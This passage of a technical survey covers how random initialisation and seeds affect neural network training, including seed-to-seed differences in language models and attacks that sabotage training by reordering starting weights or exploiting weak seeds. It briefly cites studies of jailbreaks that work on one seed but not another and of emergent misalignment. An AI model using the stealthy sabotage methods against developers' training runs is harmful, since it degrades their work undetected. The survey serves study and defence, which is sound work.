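Frankle and colleagues' copies received different training noise at every step, so their experiment could not separate the effect of that noise from the network's own instability. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise:

1. They trained a network for a chosen number of steps and made two copies.
2. They added a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
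3. They trained both copies with the same data order, the same augmentation and deterministic computation.
4. They measured how far apart the copies were at the end.

Without a perturbation, the two copies finished exactly identical, so any difference had to come from the change in the weights.

The main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Perturbations at 0.01% of the network's starting scale, applied at the start of training, reliably produced large barriers. Kwok and colleagues then kept this relative size but perturbed fewer weights, and the barrier still appeared when they changed only one of about a million. For a weight with a fan-in of 288 under the He rule, this change is about 0.000008. This perturbation is well below the noise from non-deterministic hardware, which suggests that rounding differences alone could send two runs with the same seed to different basins.

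This extreme sensitivity faded quickly. The same perturbations had far less effect when applied just 0.5% of the way through training, and halfway through, only very large ones, around 10% of the starting scale, produced a barrier. At the start, random perturbations and perturbations along the gradient of a batch of training images caused similarly large barriers. Later in training, networks tolerated random perturbations better than those along a gradient.

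### What reduces the effect

Kwok and colleagues found that lengthening the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made the networks more stable, as did replacing ResNet-20 with a wider, shallower network of similar size. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone, but perturbations at the start still caused barriers. Adam made training less stable than stochastic gradient descent. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix describe their effects in opposite ways.

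Reordering the units did not reduce the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably learned different functions, not the same function with the units reordered. The failed alignment is only moderate evidence for this. Weight matching leaves a barrier in narrow networks anyway, and their ResNet-20 was far narrower than the versions that Ainsworth and colleagues aligned completely. But in earlier work, weight matching had at least lowered the barrier between independent runs, which it did not do here.

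Kwok and colleagues found further support for this conclusion when they compared the outputs of the copies' last residual blocks on 1,000 images, using a similarity score that ignores the order of the units. The copies differed more when the perturbation was larger or earlier, and the difference grew with the barrier. Averaging the two copies' outputs also gave better accuracy when the copies were less alike, as expected if they made different mistakes.

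### Fine-tuning from pre-trained weights

Pre-trained networks are usually much more stable than randomly initialised ones. When Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, perturbations of up to 1% of the starting scale produced barriers that rounded to zero. This fits the earlier results, because fine-tuning begins long after the most sensitive phase.

More pre-training did not always improve stability, though. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model MultiBERT from checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during pre-training) at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps. On two of five language tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. One was QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The last checkpoint also gave the best accuracy on QNLI after fine-tuning, 91% against 89% and 84% for the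 other two, so lower stability did not mean a worse model.

Kwok and colleagues saw the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. Among vision transformers of the same size, one with additional training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times larger than those of one without it. They speculate that models can overfit their pre-training data and become brittle. They did not test this explanation and averaged only two runs for each fine-tuning result, so the finding is better evidence against a general rule that pre-training adds stability than for any particular cause.

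### What "sensitive to initial conditions" means here

In chaotic systems, small differences usually grow exponentially, and a simple approximation predicts the same for neural networks. Along a direction where the loss has curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a small difference between two networks by 1 − ηh. If the loss curves downward with h = −0.5 and η is 0.1, the factor is 1.05, and after 100 steps the difference is about 130 times larger. The difference can also grow where the loss curves steeply upward, because each step overshoots by more than the last.

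Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth over training in either the distance between the weights or the barrier. Their curves were also nearly the same for all sizes of perturbation, whereas under the approximation a perturbation ten times larger would leave the networks ten times further apart. The curvature argument may explain why a tiny difference begins to grow, but it does not describe what happens over a full training run, and the mechanism remains unknown.

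"Butterfly effect" is therefore a loose analogy. A tiny change to the starting weights can lead to different final weights, with a barrier in between, and probably to a somewhat different function, but it does not make the quality of the result unpredictable. Across the ResNet settings that Kwok and colleagues compared, average test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%. Two such networks can still disagree on individual images, and average accuracy does not show how often they do. These results come from small, undirected changes to normal starting weights, so they do not rule out someone deliberately choosing starting weights that lead to a bad minimum.

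Distance in weight space is not a reliable substitute for measuring the barrier. In the ResNet experiments, networks that were further apart had larger barriers, but in fine-tuned BERT models distance and barrier size had little or no relation.

### Lottery tickets

In 2019, Frankle and Carbin made a stronger claim for the importance of the random draw with their lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its initial weights happen to make successful training possible.

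They found these subnetworks by iterative magnitude pruning. The procedure trains the whole network, removes the 20% of weights closest to zero, returns the others to their starting values, and repeats. To test whether the starting values matter, an experimenter can keep the pattern of surviving weights, called the mask, and redraw their starting values at random.

Frankle and colleagues repeated this test on larger networks. The table gives test accuracy after heavy pruning:

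| Network | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, redrawn starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16, long warm-up | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% |
| VGG-16, standard training | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

In the first two rows, the original starting weights are clearly better than new ones. In the other three, they give almost no advantage, so those rows show no sign of a winning ticket at initialisation.

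The basin experiments suggest why. At these levels of pruning, the subnetworks matched the full network only if they were stable, meaning that two copies trained with different data orders had no barrier between them. Frankle and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their values from slightly later in training, instead of their starting values. The subnetworks of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 became stable when these values came from within the first 2% of training, and those of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 when they came from within the first 6%. The subnetworks began to match the full network's accuracy at about the same points, so in larger networks a short period of training provides the stability that the random starting values lack.

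A mask is also tied to the starting weights that produced it and usually works poorly with others. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the order of the hidden units. A new random start leads to a basin where the units are in a different order, so the old mask removes the wrong weights. Adnan, Jain and colleagues reordered the mask to fit the new basin and report significantly better generalisation than with the original mask on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This supports the idea that much of a ticket's value lies in a structure that other random starts can share.

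The starting values still matter in some settings. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same kind of test to Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Winning tickets did better than subnetworks with redrawn weights or shuffled masks, and the gap was largest in a small vision transformer.

### Curvature around the starting weights

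The shape of the landscape near the start depends more on the distribution than on the particular draw. If a layer has N weights with standard deviation σ, a random draw lies at a distance close to σ√N from the all-zero point. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs under the He rule, this distance is 0.0625 × 512 = 32, and nearly every draw falls within 0.15 of it. The distance from zero is therefore set almost entirely by the distribution, and the seed determines the direction.

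Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, measured how the loss curves at different distances. They used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D are the curvatures along D perpendicular directions, positive where the surface bends upward. Their measure is

R = Σλᵢ / √(Σλᵢ²)

Across random directions, the average curvature is R/√2 standard deviations above zero. At the distance that the Glorot rule gives, R was about 6.3, which puts the average about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, so the surface bent upward in almost every random direction. Fort and Scherlis found values of R this high only in a band of distances, which they named the Goldilocks zone. Common initialisation rules place networks inside it. The measurements varied little between random draws at the same distance.

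They then restricted training to a small random slice of the landscape. Training worked well when the slice passed through the zone and poorly when it did not. They also found hints that the individual draw can matter a little. On MNIST, choosing the draw with the highest curvature measure or the lowest initial loss among several sped up training.

Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, showed that distance from zero does not define the zone. In an L-layer ReLU network without biases, dividing the outputs by c^L before turning them into probabilities cancels the effect of multiplying all weights by c. Also multiplying the learning rate by c² makes training follow the same path at the new scale. For example, dividing the outputs by 8 and multiplying the learning rate by 4 compensates for doubling the weights of a three-layer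 network. The rescaled network has the same curvature measure as the original, although it is twice as far from zero.

Without such corrections, the high positive curvature disappears at both extremes. Very large weights make the network so confident that its predicted probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the weights, while very small weights make the outputs themselves hardly respond. Vysogorets and colleagues also found that the zone predicts successful training imperfectly. In one set-up with LeNet-5, a slight increase in the starting scale ruined learning even though the network was still well inside the zone. High positive curvature is therefore common among good starting points but does not guarantee that training will work.

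### The boundary between stable and divergent training

Whether training converges can also depend on very small differences in its settings. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained small networks with many combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rates of different layers, and mapped which converged and which diverged. The boundary between them was fractal, showing new detail at every magnification over more than ten orders of magnitude.

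According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which extends the approach to decoder-only transformers, the original networks had 16 hidden units and 272 trainable weights. The boundary's fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, depending on the set-up. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a boundary with a dimension near 2 is so intricate that it almost fills an area. Near the boundary, a tiny change in a learning rate can turn a successful run into a failed one.

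*Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced such boundaries without a neural network, by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss function. They appeared once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex, meaning that it curves downward in places. The fractal boundary separates successful training from failed training, whereas the networks in the perturbation experiments of Kwok and colleagues all trained successfully and differed only in which basin they reached.

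## How much trained models differ from seed to seed

Two networks trained from different seeds can finish in separate basins and still get almost the same test score. Suppose each answers 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. They may get the same questions wrong, or they may share no mistakes and so disagree on 30% of the questions. The effect of a seed therefore includes both how much the average score changes between runs and how often the runs disagree on particular inputs.

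Zhou, Savova and Wang (*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, 2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, on 13 tasks with five seeds each to measure how the seed affects overall scores and individual predictions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two of the models typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Accuracy varied far more on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, with a mean of 73.2% and a standard deviation of 12.8 points. No seed, including 42, which some practitioners believe to be lucky, was best across the tasks.

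### Fifty pre-training runs

Fine-tuned copies of one model share almost all their starting weights, so researchers have to repeat the pre-training to see how much models differ when every weight is drawn afresh. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this for five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It added nine runs to the existing one at each size, for a total of 50. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the training data.

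Average performance was stable. On the tests that these models could do better than by guessing, accuracy at a given size was similar for nearly all seeds, larger models generally did better, and learning went through the same phases at about the same steps. Agreement on individual questions was much lower. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On two sets of science questions, the agreement between each new run and the original peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at around 0.5 for most of the 143,000 training steps. If a question has four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give different answers to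 37.5% of the questions.

Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurred because all the models chose the same wrong answers before they had learned much. The models are also small by current standards, and stronger ones would probably agree more often on such questions because they would get more of them right.

Two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, with seeds 3 and 4, did clearly worse than the others. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Statistics of their weights, such as size and spread, diverged from those of the other runs long before the accuracy fell. These statistics were not a practical early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final accuracy reliably. None of the 40 smaller models failed this way, but two failures are too few to show that larger models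 are more prone to it.

### Four phases of convergence and divergence

Agreement on answers ignores how confident each model is. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models give to every possible next token. They used five PolyPythias seeds at each size and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models p and p′,

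KL(p, p′) = Σ p(s) · ln(p(s)/p′(s))

where the sum runs over all tokens s. It is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23, although both would choose the same token.

Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, and the divergence hardly changes.
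2. Between steps 16 and 256, the models become much more alike, because they all learn how common each token is.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they diverge sharply as they begin to use the context, each in its own way.
4. From about step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they began.

The loss falls throughout, so in the third phase every model gets better at predicting text while becoming less like the others. The fourth phase begins at about the time models develop induction heads, parts of the attention layers that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these may stabilise training. The only evidence for this is the timing, and the learning-rate warm-up also ends at around the same point.

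The average divergence also hides large differences between kinds of words. Models converged well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than they had been before training. (The five runs at 410 million parameters include seed 3, one of the two failed runs, so the typical divergence at that size may be smaller than the measurements suggest.)

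### Separating initialisation from data order

The PolyPythias comparisons cannot show how much of the variation comes from the starting weights, because the data order changes with them. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, separated the two. They trained a language model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, with five runs in each of three conditions:

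| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss | Variance (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation and data order | 0.0082 | 67 |
| Initialisation alone | 0.0076 | 58 |
| Data order alone | 0.0072 | 52 |

If the two sources acted separately, their variances would add up to 110 millionths, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0105. The measured value with both varied is only 0.0082. One explanation is that much of the variation belongs to the combination of starting weights and data order. The total variance is then

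V = V_I + V_D + V_ID

where V_I is the part due to the starting weights whatever the data order, V_D is the part due to the data order whatever the starting weights, and V_ID is the part due to their combination. Changing only the starting weights also changes the combination, so that condition measures V_I + V_ID. The data-order condition measures V_D + V_ID. Adding the two counts V_ID twice. On these figures, the combination accounts for about 63% of the total variance, the starting weights for 23% and the data order for 14%.

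Unstable training would produce this result. Any early difference sends a run down a new, unpredictable path, and a second difference only replaces that path with another. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of instability produced most of the variation in the final loss, and the single-weight perturbations described above had a similar effect on basins.

However, five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval around 0.0082 runs from about 0.005 to 0.024. The figures are therefore not enough to establish which source matters more, and on their own they do not rule out simple addition.

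A larger experiment also suggests that the combination of starting weights and data order matters. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) paired each of ten seeds' starting weights with every other seed's data order, pre-trained a model for each of the 90 combinations, and tested how well it generalised after fine-tuning. A seed's original score did not predict how its starting weights would do with other data orders (the correlation was −0.12) or how its data order would do with other starting weights (0.02). There was no sign that some starting weights do well with any data order. However, each combination was run only once, and random variation between runs would also push these correlations towards zero.

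Kim and colleagues' models also differed in what they got wrong. Averaging the predictions of five models that differed in both sources raised the mean score on three benchmarks from 58.5% to 63.0%, which would not happen if they all made the same mistakes. Varying either source alone gave most of the improvement in loss. Averaging the weights of two models instead lowered the score to about 35%, close to guessing, as expected of models in separate basins.

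### Runs that vary only the starting weights

Kim and colleagues' second condition is one of the few direct measurements of the effect of initialisation alone in language models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) provides another at a larger scale. It reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, were relatively stable, as was the models' average prediction error on Wikipedia text.

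The PolyPythias release also includes three models with 160 million parameters that supposedly differ from the original only in their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared their first checkpoints with those of the original and found that the three models share both its starting weights and its data order. Yet by the end of training, they were about as far from the original in weight space as models trained with a different data order. Some other difference between the runs must have caused them to diverge.

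This mislabelling undermines at least one later comparison. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these models to study how the influence of different kinds of training data changes over time, and suggested that this influence may depend somewhat more on data order than on initialisation. But the models meant to differ in initialisation all started from the same weights.

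### Capabilities that arrive by chance

Some capabilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, which researchers call emergence. Most studies of emergence use one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models at each size and found that, near the threshold, the seed can determine whether a model has the capability at all.

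Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, models tended to score either well or badly, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped.

Suppose, for example, that successful models score 90% and failed ones 10%. If the chance of success rises with model size from 40% to 60%, the average score rises only from 42% to 58%, while the most common score goes from 10% to 90%. Someone who trains a single model at each size will probably see a sudden jump in scores.

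The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the model's loss on the hardest digit. They checked this because the original scoring counts a 40-digit answer with one wrong digit as completely wrong, which could have created the two humps.

Training large models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a pre-trained language model, and redrew only its last attention layer and its output layer. They then continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 80 seeds for each mixture. For the version with half a billion parameters, the results were:

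| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | mostly near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | all around 25% or above |

Guessing gives 25%, so the lower group had not learned to answer in the required format. The ability that emerged was mainly to give a valid answer rather than the right one. A larger, 1.5-billion-parameter version reached the upper group with all 80 seeds when MMLU questions made up 10% of the data.

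Larger models were not always more predictable. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from training examples that fitted either of two rules. For "the dog that can bark will run", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and gives "will the dog that can bark run?" The simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "can the dog that bark will run?" Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models therefore applied their rule more consistently, even when it was the wrong one.

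### Attention patterns learned at random times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when a capability appears during training. They gave Pythia models short prompts, such as the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by those from 1 to 8, and looked for the first saved checkpoint that predicted the correct next token. Across ten runs at each size, all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters eventually continued this sequence correctly, but some smaller ones never did. The point at which models first succeeded varied widely between runs, though larger models succeeded earlier on average.

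The probability of the right answer usually rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. At the same time, some attention heads (parallel units in an attention layer, each of which weights the tokens differently) shifted from averaging over the whole text to focusing on particular tokens. In the number sequence, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy.

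To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took them from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the one before it. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the difference in performance. This is convincing evidence that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns, but it doesn't explain why one run develops them thousands of steps before another.

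Neither group isolated the effect of the starting weights. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, the seed also changed the data order, and in their MMLU runs it changed the starting weights of only a small part of the network. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between the Pythia runs to initialisation, but the runs appear to be the PolyPythias runs, in which the data order also varies.

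### Underspecification

Researchers had noticed much earlier that equally accurate models can behave differently when conditions change. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen reported that BERT models with similar test scores varied widely in how they generalised. D'Amour and colleagues later called the general problem underspecification. The training data and procedure do not determine which of many equally accurate models will result, and testing on data that resembles the training data does not reveal how those models differ.

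Zhao and colleagues add that models can fall into separate groups instead of spreading evenly. In the question experiment, an average of 80% could mean that four out of five models always use the correct rule and the fifth never does, so no individual model behaves like the average. Fehlauer and colleagues' models agreed least on rare tokens, which suggests looking for such differences on unusual inputs.

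### Safety tests on one trained model

A safety test measures the behaviour of one set of weights. If a developer retrains the model with the same code and data and a different seed, the average scores will probably be similar, but the new model may respond differently to unusual prompts or lack a capability that the first one had. The developer therefore has to repeat the safety tests, especially those for rare behaviour.

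Testing a few seeds is not enough to rule out rare bad outcomes. If a share q of all training runs turn out badly, the chance that n randomly chosen runs include none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each run has a 5% chance of showing the problem (q = 5%), five runs will all be free of it 77% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Five good runs out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In PolyPythias, two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs failed, and someone who picked three of the ten at random would miss both failures 47% of the time. These calculations assume that nobody chose the seed deliberately.

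Few developers can afford so many runs. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used three seeds for each of two configurations at 3 billion parameters and ran every other configuration once.

Few studies seem to have directly measured how safety behaviour varies across pre-training seeds. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier studies had examined how models refuse harmful requests within one training run or across different kinds of models, but never across runs with the same data recipe. The paper's main claim is that prompts that get past the refusals of one such model may fail on another. It also cites a finding that, on average, random sampling of words reverses a single model's decision to refuse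 or comply on about a quarter of prompts. Comparing seeds therefore requires many answers per prompt, to distinguish differences between the models from this sampling noise.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide more evidence from fine-tuning in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They tested 12 open models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, and only two showed the effect consistently across seeds.

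Fine-tuning runs of a given model all start from the same published weights, so they miss any variation between pre-training seeds. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, the pre-training seed explained 89.9% of the variance in how well models generalised after fine-tuning. If safety behaviour follows the same pattern, repeating only the fine-tuning will greatly underestimate how much the model could differ if it were retrained from scratch.

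## Sabotage of training through the starting weights

An unlucky random seed can ruin a training run, as happened with two of the PolyPythias models. An attacker who controls the starting weights could cause similar failures on purpose, by choosing or rearranging the weights to harm the model that the victim trains from them. This is called adversarial initialisation. A developer who sees poor results has many ordinary explanations to rule out before suspecting sabotage.

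### What the attacker controls

Grosse, Trost and colleagues described this threat in *Adversarial Initialization*, a paper they later revised. In their scenario, a company starts training a network for a new task. A competitor breaks in and replaces the company's deep learning library, or publishes a tampered copy that the company downloads. The attacker can use whatever the company passes to the library, such as layer sizes and the learning rate, but knows nothing about the task or the data.

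The attacker wants the network to reach only mediocre accuracy. Developers would look for a fault if the network did no better than guessing, but with mediocre accuracy they may conclude that the task is hard or that they need more data, and delay or abandon the product.

Anyone who can rewrite the library could also do harm in other ways. Grosse and colleagues considered several and found them easier to notice. Developers would discover a changed learning rate or dropout rate when they tuned those settings. Smaller layers would be visible in the saved model, and basic statistics would reveal weights of the wrong magnitude. Few developers look at individual starting weights, because they expect them to be random. The attack's main advantage is therefore stealth, which it loses if a developer inspects those weights.

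Some attackers need less access. They might tamper only with the PRNG, influence the seed, or publish starting weights for others to download.

### Weak seeds and generators

Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 machine learning frameworks and libraries and found no common policy on seeds. By default, PyTorch takes its seed from the operating system, which gathers randomness from physical sources. On 32-bit Windows, PyTorch uses the system time instead. JAX leaves every seed to the user. Keras uses a fixed text string, and its TensorFlow version picks one of a billion numbers.

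Seeds based on the time are easy to guess, and anyone who knows the seed can work out the starting weights, the batch order and the dropout choices. If an attacker knows when a program started to within ten seconds, and the clock counts microseconds, there are only ten million seeds to try. Prabhu and colleagues applied this idea to TensorFlow Federated, which trains one model on data held by many participants. They argued that a participant could estimate when the server started, recover the random noise that protects the others' data, and subtract it.

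The usual generators are also not cryptographically secure, so a feasible amount of computation can distinguish their output from true randomness. This matters most for privacy noise. Only two of the libraries, Opacus and Diffprivlib, offered secure noise, and it was off by default in Opacus. Predictability is less serious for the starting weights, because knowing them in advance does not damage the model. A saboteur has to change the weights or choose the seed.

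Prabhu and colleagues divided attacks by target: the seed, a library that the framework depends on, or the framework itself. In each case, an attacker can exploit an existing weakness or tamper with the software. Control of the framework allows the most harm but is easier to discover. The table shows the harms they list and their evidence for each.

| Use of randomness | Possible harm | Evidence |
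|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Lower accuracy, slower training | Earlier experiments by Grosse and colleagues |
| Order of training examples | Slower training, backdoors, unfair behaviour | Earlier work |
| Data augmentation | Backdoors | Earlier work |
| Dropout | Poor accuracy on chosen classes | Earlier work |
| Noise used to certify robustness | False guarantees | Earlier work |
| Noise that protects private data | Exposure of training data | Attack described, no results reported |
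| Splitting data into training and test sets | Missing classes, lower accuracy | Suggested as possible |
| Random choice of pooling regions | Poor generalisation | Suggested as possible, no known attack |

Prabhu and colleagues did not report the accuracy of any model under attack. They showed that DeltaSiege, a tool for auditing privacy guarantees, found about as many violations with a secure generator as with an insecure one, so it cannot detect an insecure generator. Their survey is strong evidence that frameworks handle randomness carelessly, but it provides little evidence of how much damage an attacker could do.

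### RNGGuard

Their defence, RNGGuard, first scans a library's source code for every function that depends on random numbers. When a program runs, RNGGuard replaces the core random functions in memory, so the user does not have to rebuild the library. In static mode, it enforces safe seeding and requires a cryptographically secure generator where privacy depends on one. In dynamic mode, it also runs statistical tests on samples of the numbers and warns if they depart from the expected distribution.

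Prabhu and colleagues measured how much each mode slowed one epoch of training. Without privacy protection, the epoch took 15 seconds normally, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. With privacy protection, static mode added 16.5% to the time. They give two inconsistent figures for dynamic mode in this setting, an overhead of 650% and a rise from 55 to 571 seconds, which is about 940%. Running the tests alongside training cut the time to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence as well cut it to 108. Static mode is therefore fast enough for routine use, but even the fastest version of dynamic mode roughly doubles the training time.

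The defence, RNGGuard, was tested on a version of PyTorch's He initialisation altered to return uniformly distributed weights instead of normally distributed ones. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the correct distribution. After 25 epochs, a model with restored weights reached 21.37% accuracy, against 21.09% for an untampered model. Both figures are low for a ten-class task, so they are weak evidence that the defence preserves performance. The tampering may also have been harmless, since uniform starting weights are common and often work well.

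The tests in RNGGuard's dynamic mode compare the distribution of values, so they can miss an attack that rearranges the values without changing them after they leave the generator. Prabhu and colleagues cite such an attack but do not report testing RNGGuard against it.

### The right weights in the wrong order

Grosse and colleagues' attack reorders the weights within each layer after the library has drawn them correctly. The values stay the same, and so do their mean and variance, but many ReLU units stop responding.

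If a unit has 100 inputs, all equal to 0.5, a bias of zero, and weights with random signs and a standard deviation of 0.1, its weighted sum is typically about 0.5 in size and is positive half the time. If the weights are the same size but all negative, the sum is about −4. ReLU turns this into zero, and since its slope there is also zero, the unit's weights receive no gradient and gradient descent cannot reactivate the unit directly. Other units get the positive weights and produce large outputs, but a matching rearrangement in the next layer cancels their effect.

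The inputs have to be mostly positive for this to work. They usually are, because developers often scale image data to between 0 and 1, and ReLU outputs are never negative. In the revised paper, *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse and colleagues calculated that the chance of silencing a unit hardly depends on other properties of the data and rises with the number of inputs. An unusually large positive bias lowers the chance.

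Earlier theory had shown that silent units can stop a network from learning. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that, when a flat boundary can divide the data into two classes, a two-layer ReLU network always has weight settings where the gradient is zero but the loss is still high. At these settings, all the hidden units are silent on at least half of the examples, and the network already classifies the rest well enough that they produce no gradient. In one of the paper's examples, a small network is likely to get stuck this way from a random start, while a large enough one is likely to avoid it. Even in a wide network, however, someone could still choose such weights deliberately.

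Such an arrangement would almost never arise by chance. If a layer has N weights, the probability that the k smallest all land in a chosen set of k positions is

k! (N − k)! / N!

For a layer of only 100 weights with k = 50, this is about 1 in 10²⁹. A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so even trying every seed would almost certainly fail. The attacker has to alter the weights after the draw or supply them directly.

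### What the reordering did

Grosse and colleagues trained 50 networks with different seeds for each version of the attack, and another 50 with the same seeds but no attack. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. On CIFAR-10 they used LeNet, a small convolutional network.

In the shift attack, the attacker chooses how many units to leave working. The attack reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from over 90% to about 50%, and on MNIST from over 98% to at most about 50%. LeNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65% to between 43% and 50% on average in the milder versions, and most networks failed to learn in the harsher ones. The attacker had to silence nearly the whole layer, because the fully connected networks reached normal accuracy with only about a dozen working units.

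The soft knockout attack, which makes units likely to be silent without fixing how many still work, was harder to control. Fully connected networks mostly either learned nothing or recovered to normal accuracy after longer training. Grosse and colleagues concluded that a network can recover as long as some of its weights still have a chance of being updated. LeNet did not recover, and its best accuracy stayed below 50%.

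Changing the optimiser or initialisation rule did not prevent the damage, and changing the learning rate helped little. On MNIST, it raised the best accuracy under the shift attack only from 40% to 55%, still far below normal, and higher rates made more networks fail completely. The reordering had little effect on very small networks, as expected if the attack works better with more inputs per unit. These results are good evidence of a serious weakness in small, plain ReLU networks. The 2020 conference version, *On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks*, gives the same main result for Fashion-MNIST.

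### Would a developer notice?

The attacked networks' loss curves were worse than usual but otherwise looked normal. To find out how developers might react, Grosse and colleagues collected questions about failing networks from two programming forums in 2019 and 2020. For 115 questions about networks with poor accuracy, answers most often suggested a bug (32% of questions), the data (31%) or the model (30%). Only four questions received advice that might have exposed the attack, and three of those described symptoms that did not match it. This is reasonable evidence about the advice an individual developer would have found online at the time, but not about how a large laboratory investigates a failed run.

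In the earlier version, Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that plotting the weights is enough to reveal the attack, because the large and small values form visible blocks. Shuffling the weights undoes the damage, since independent random values in a random order are equivalent to an ordinary draw, provided the attacker does not control the generator used to shuffle them. Training on a well-known dataset such as MNIST would also reveal the problem, because developers know what accuracy to expect, although an attacker could avoid tampering with networks of the shape used for that dataset.

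Grosse and colleagues also found that bad starts can happen naturally. Some of their untampered networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST reached only 60% or 80% accuracy, so a single disappointing run does not prove sabotage. They thought that attacks harder to detect than theirs might exist.

### Starting points that lead to bad solutions

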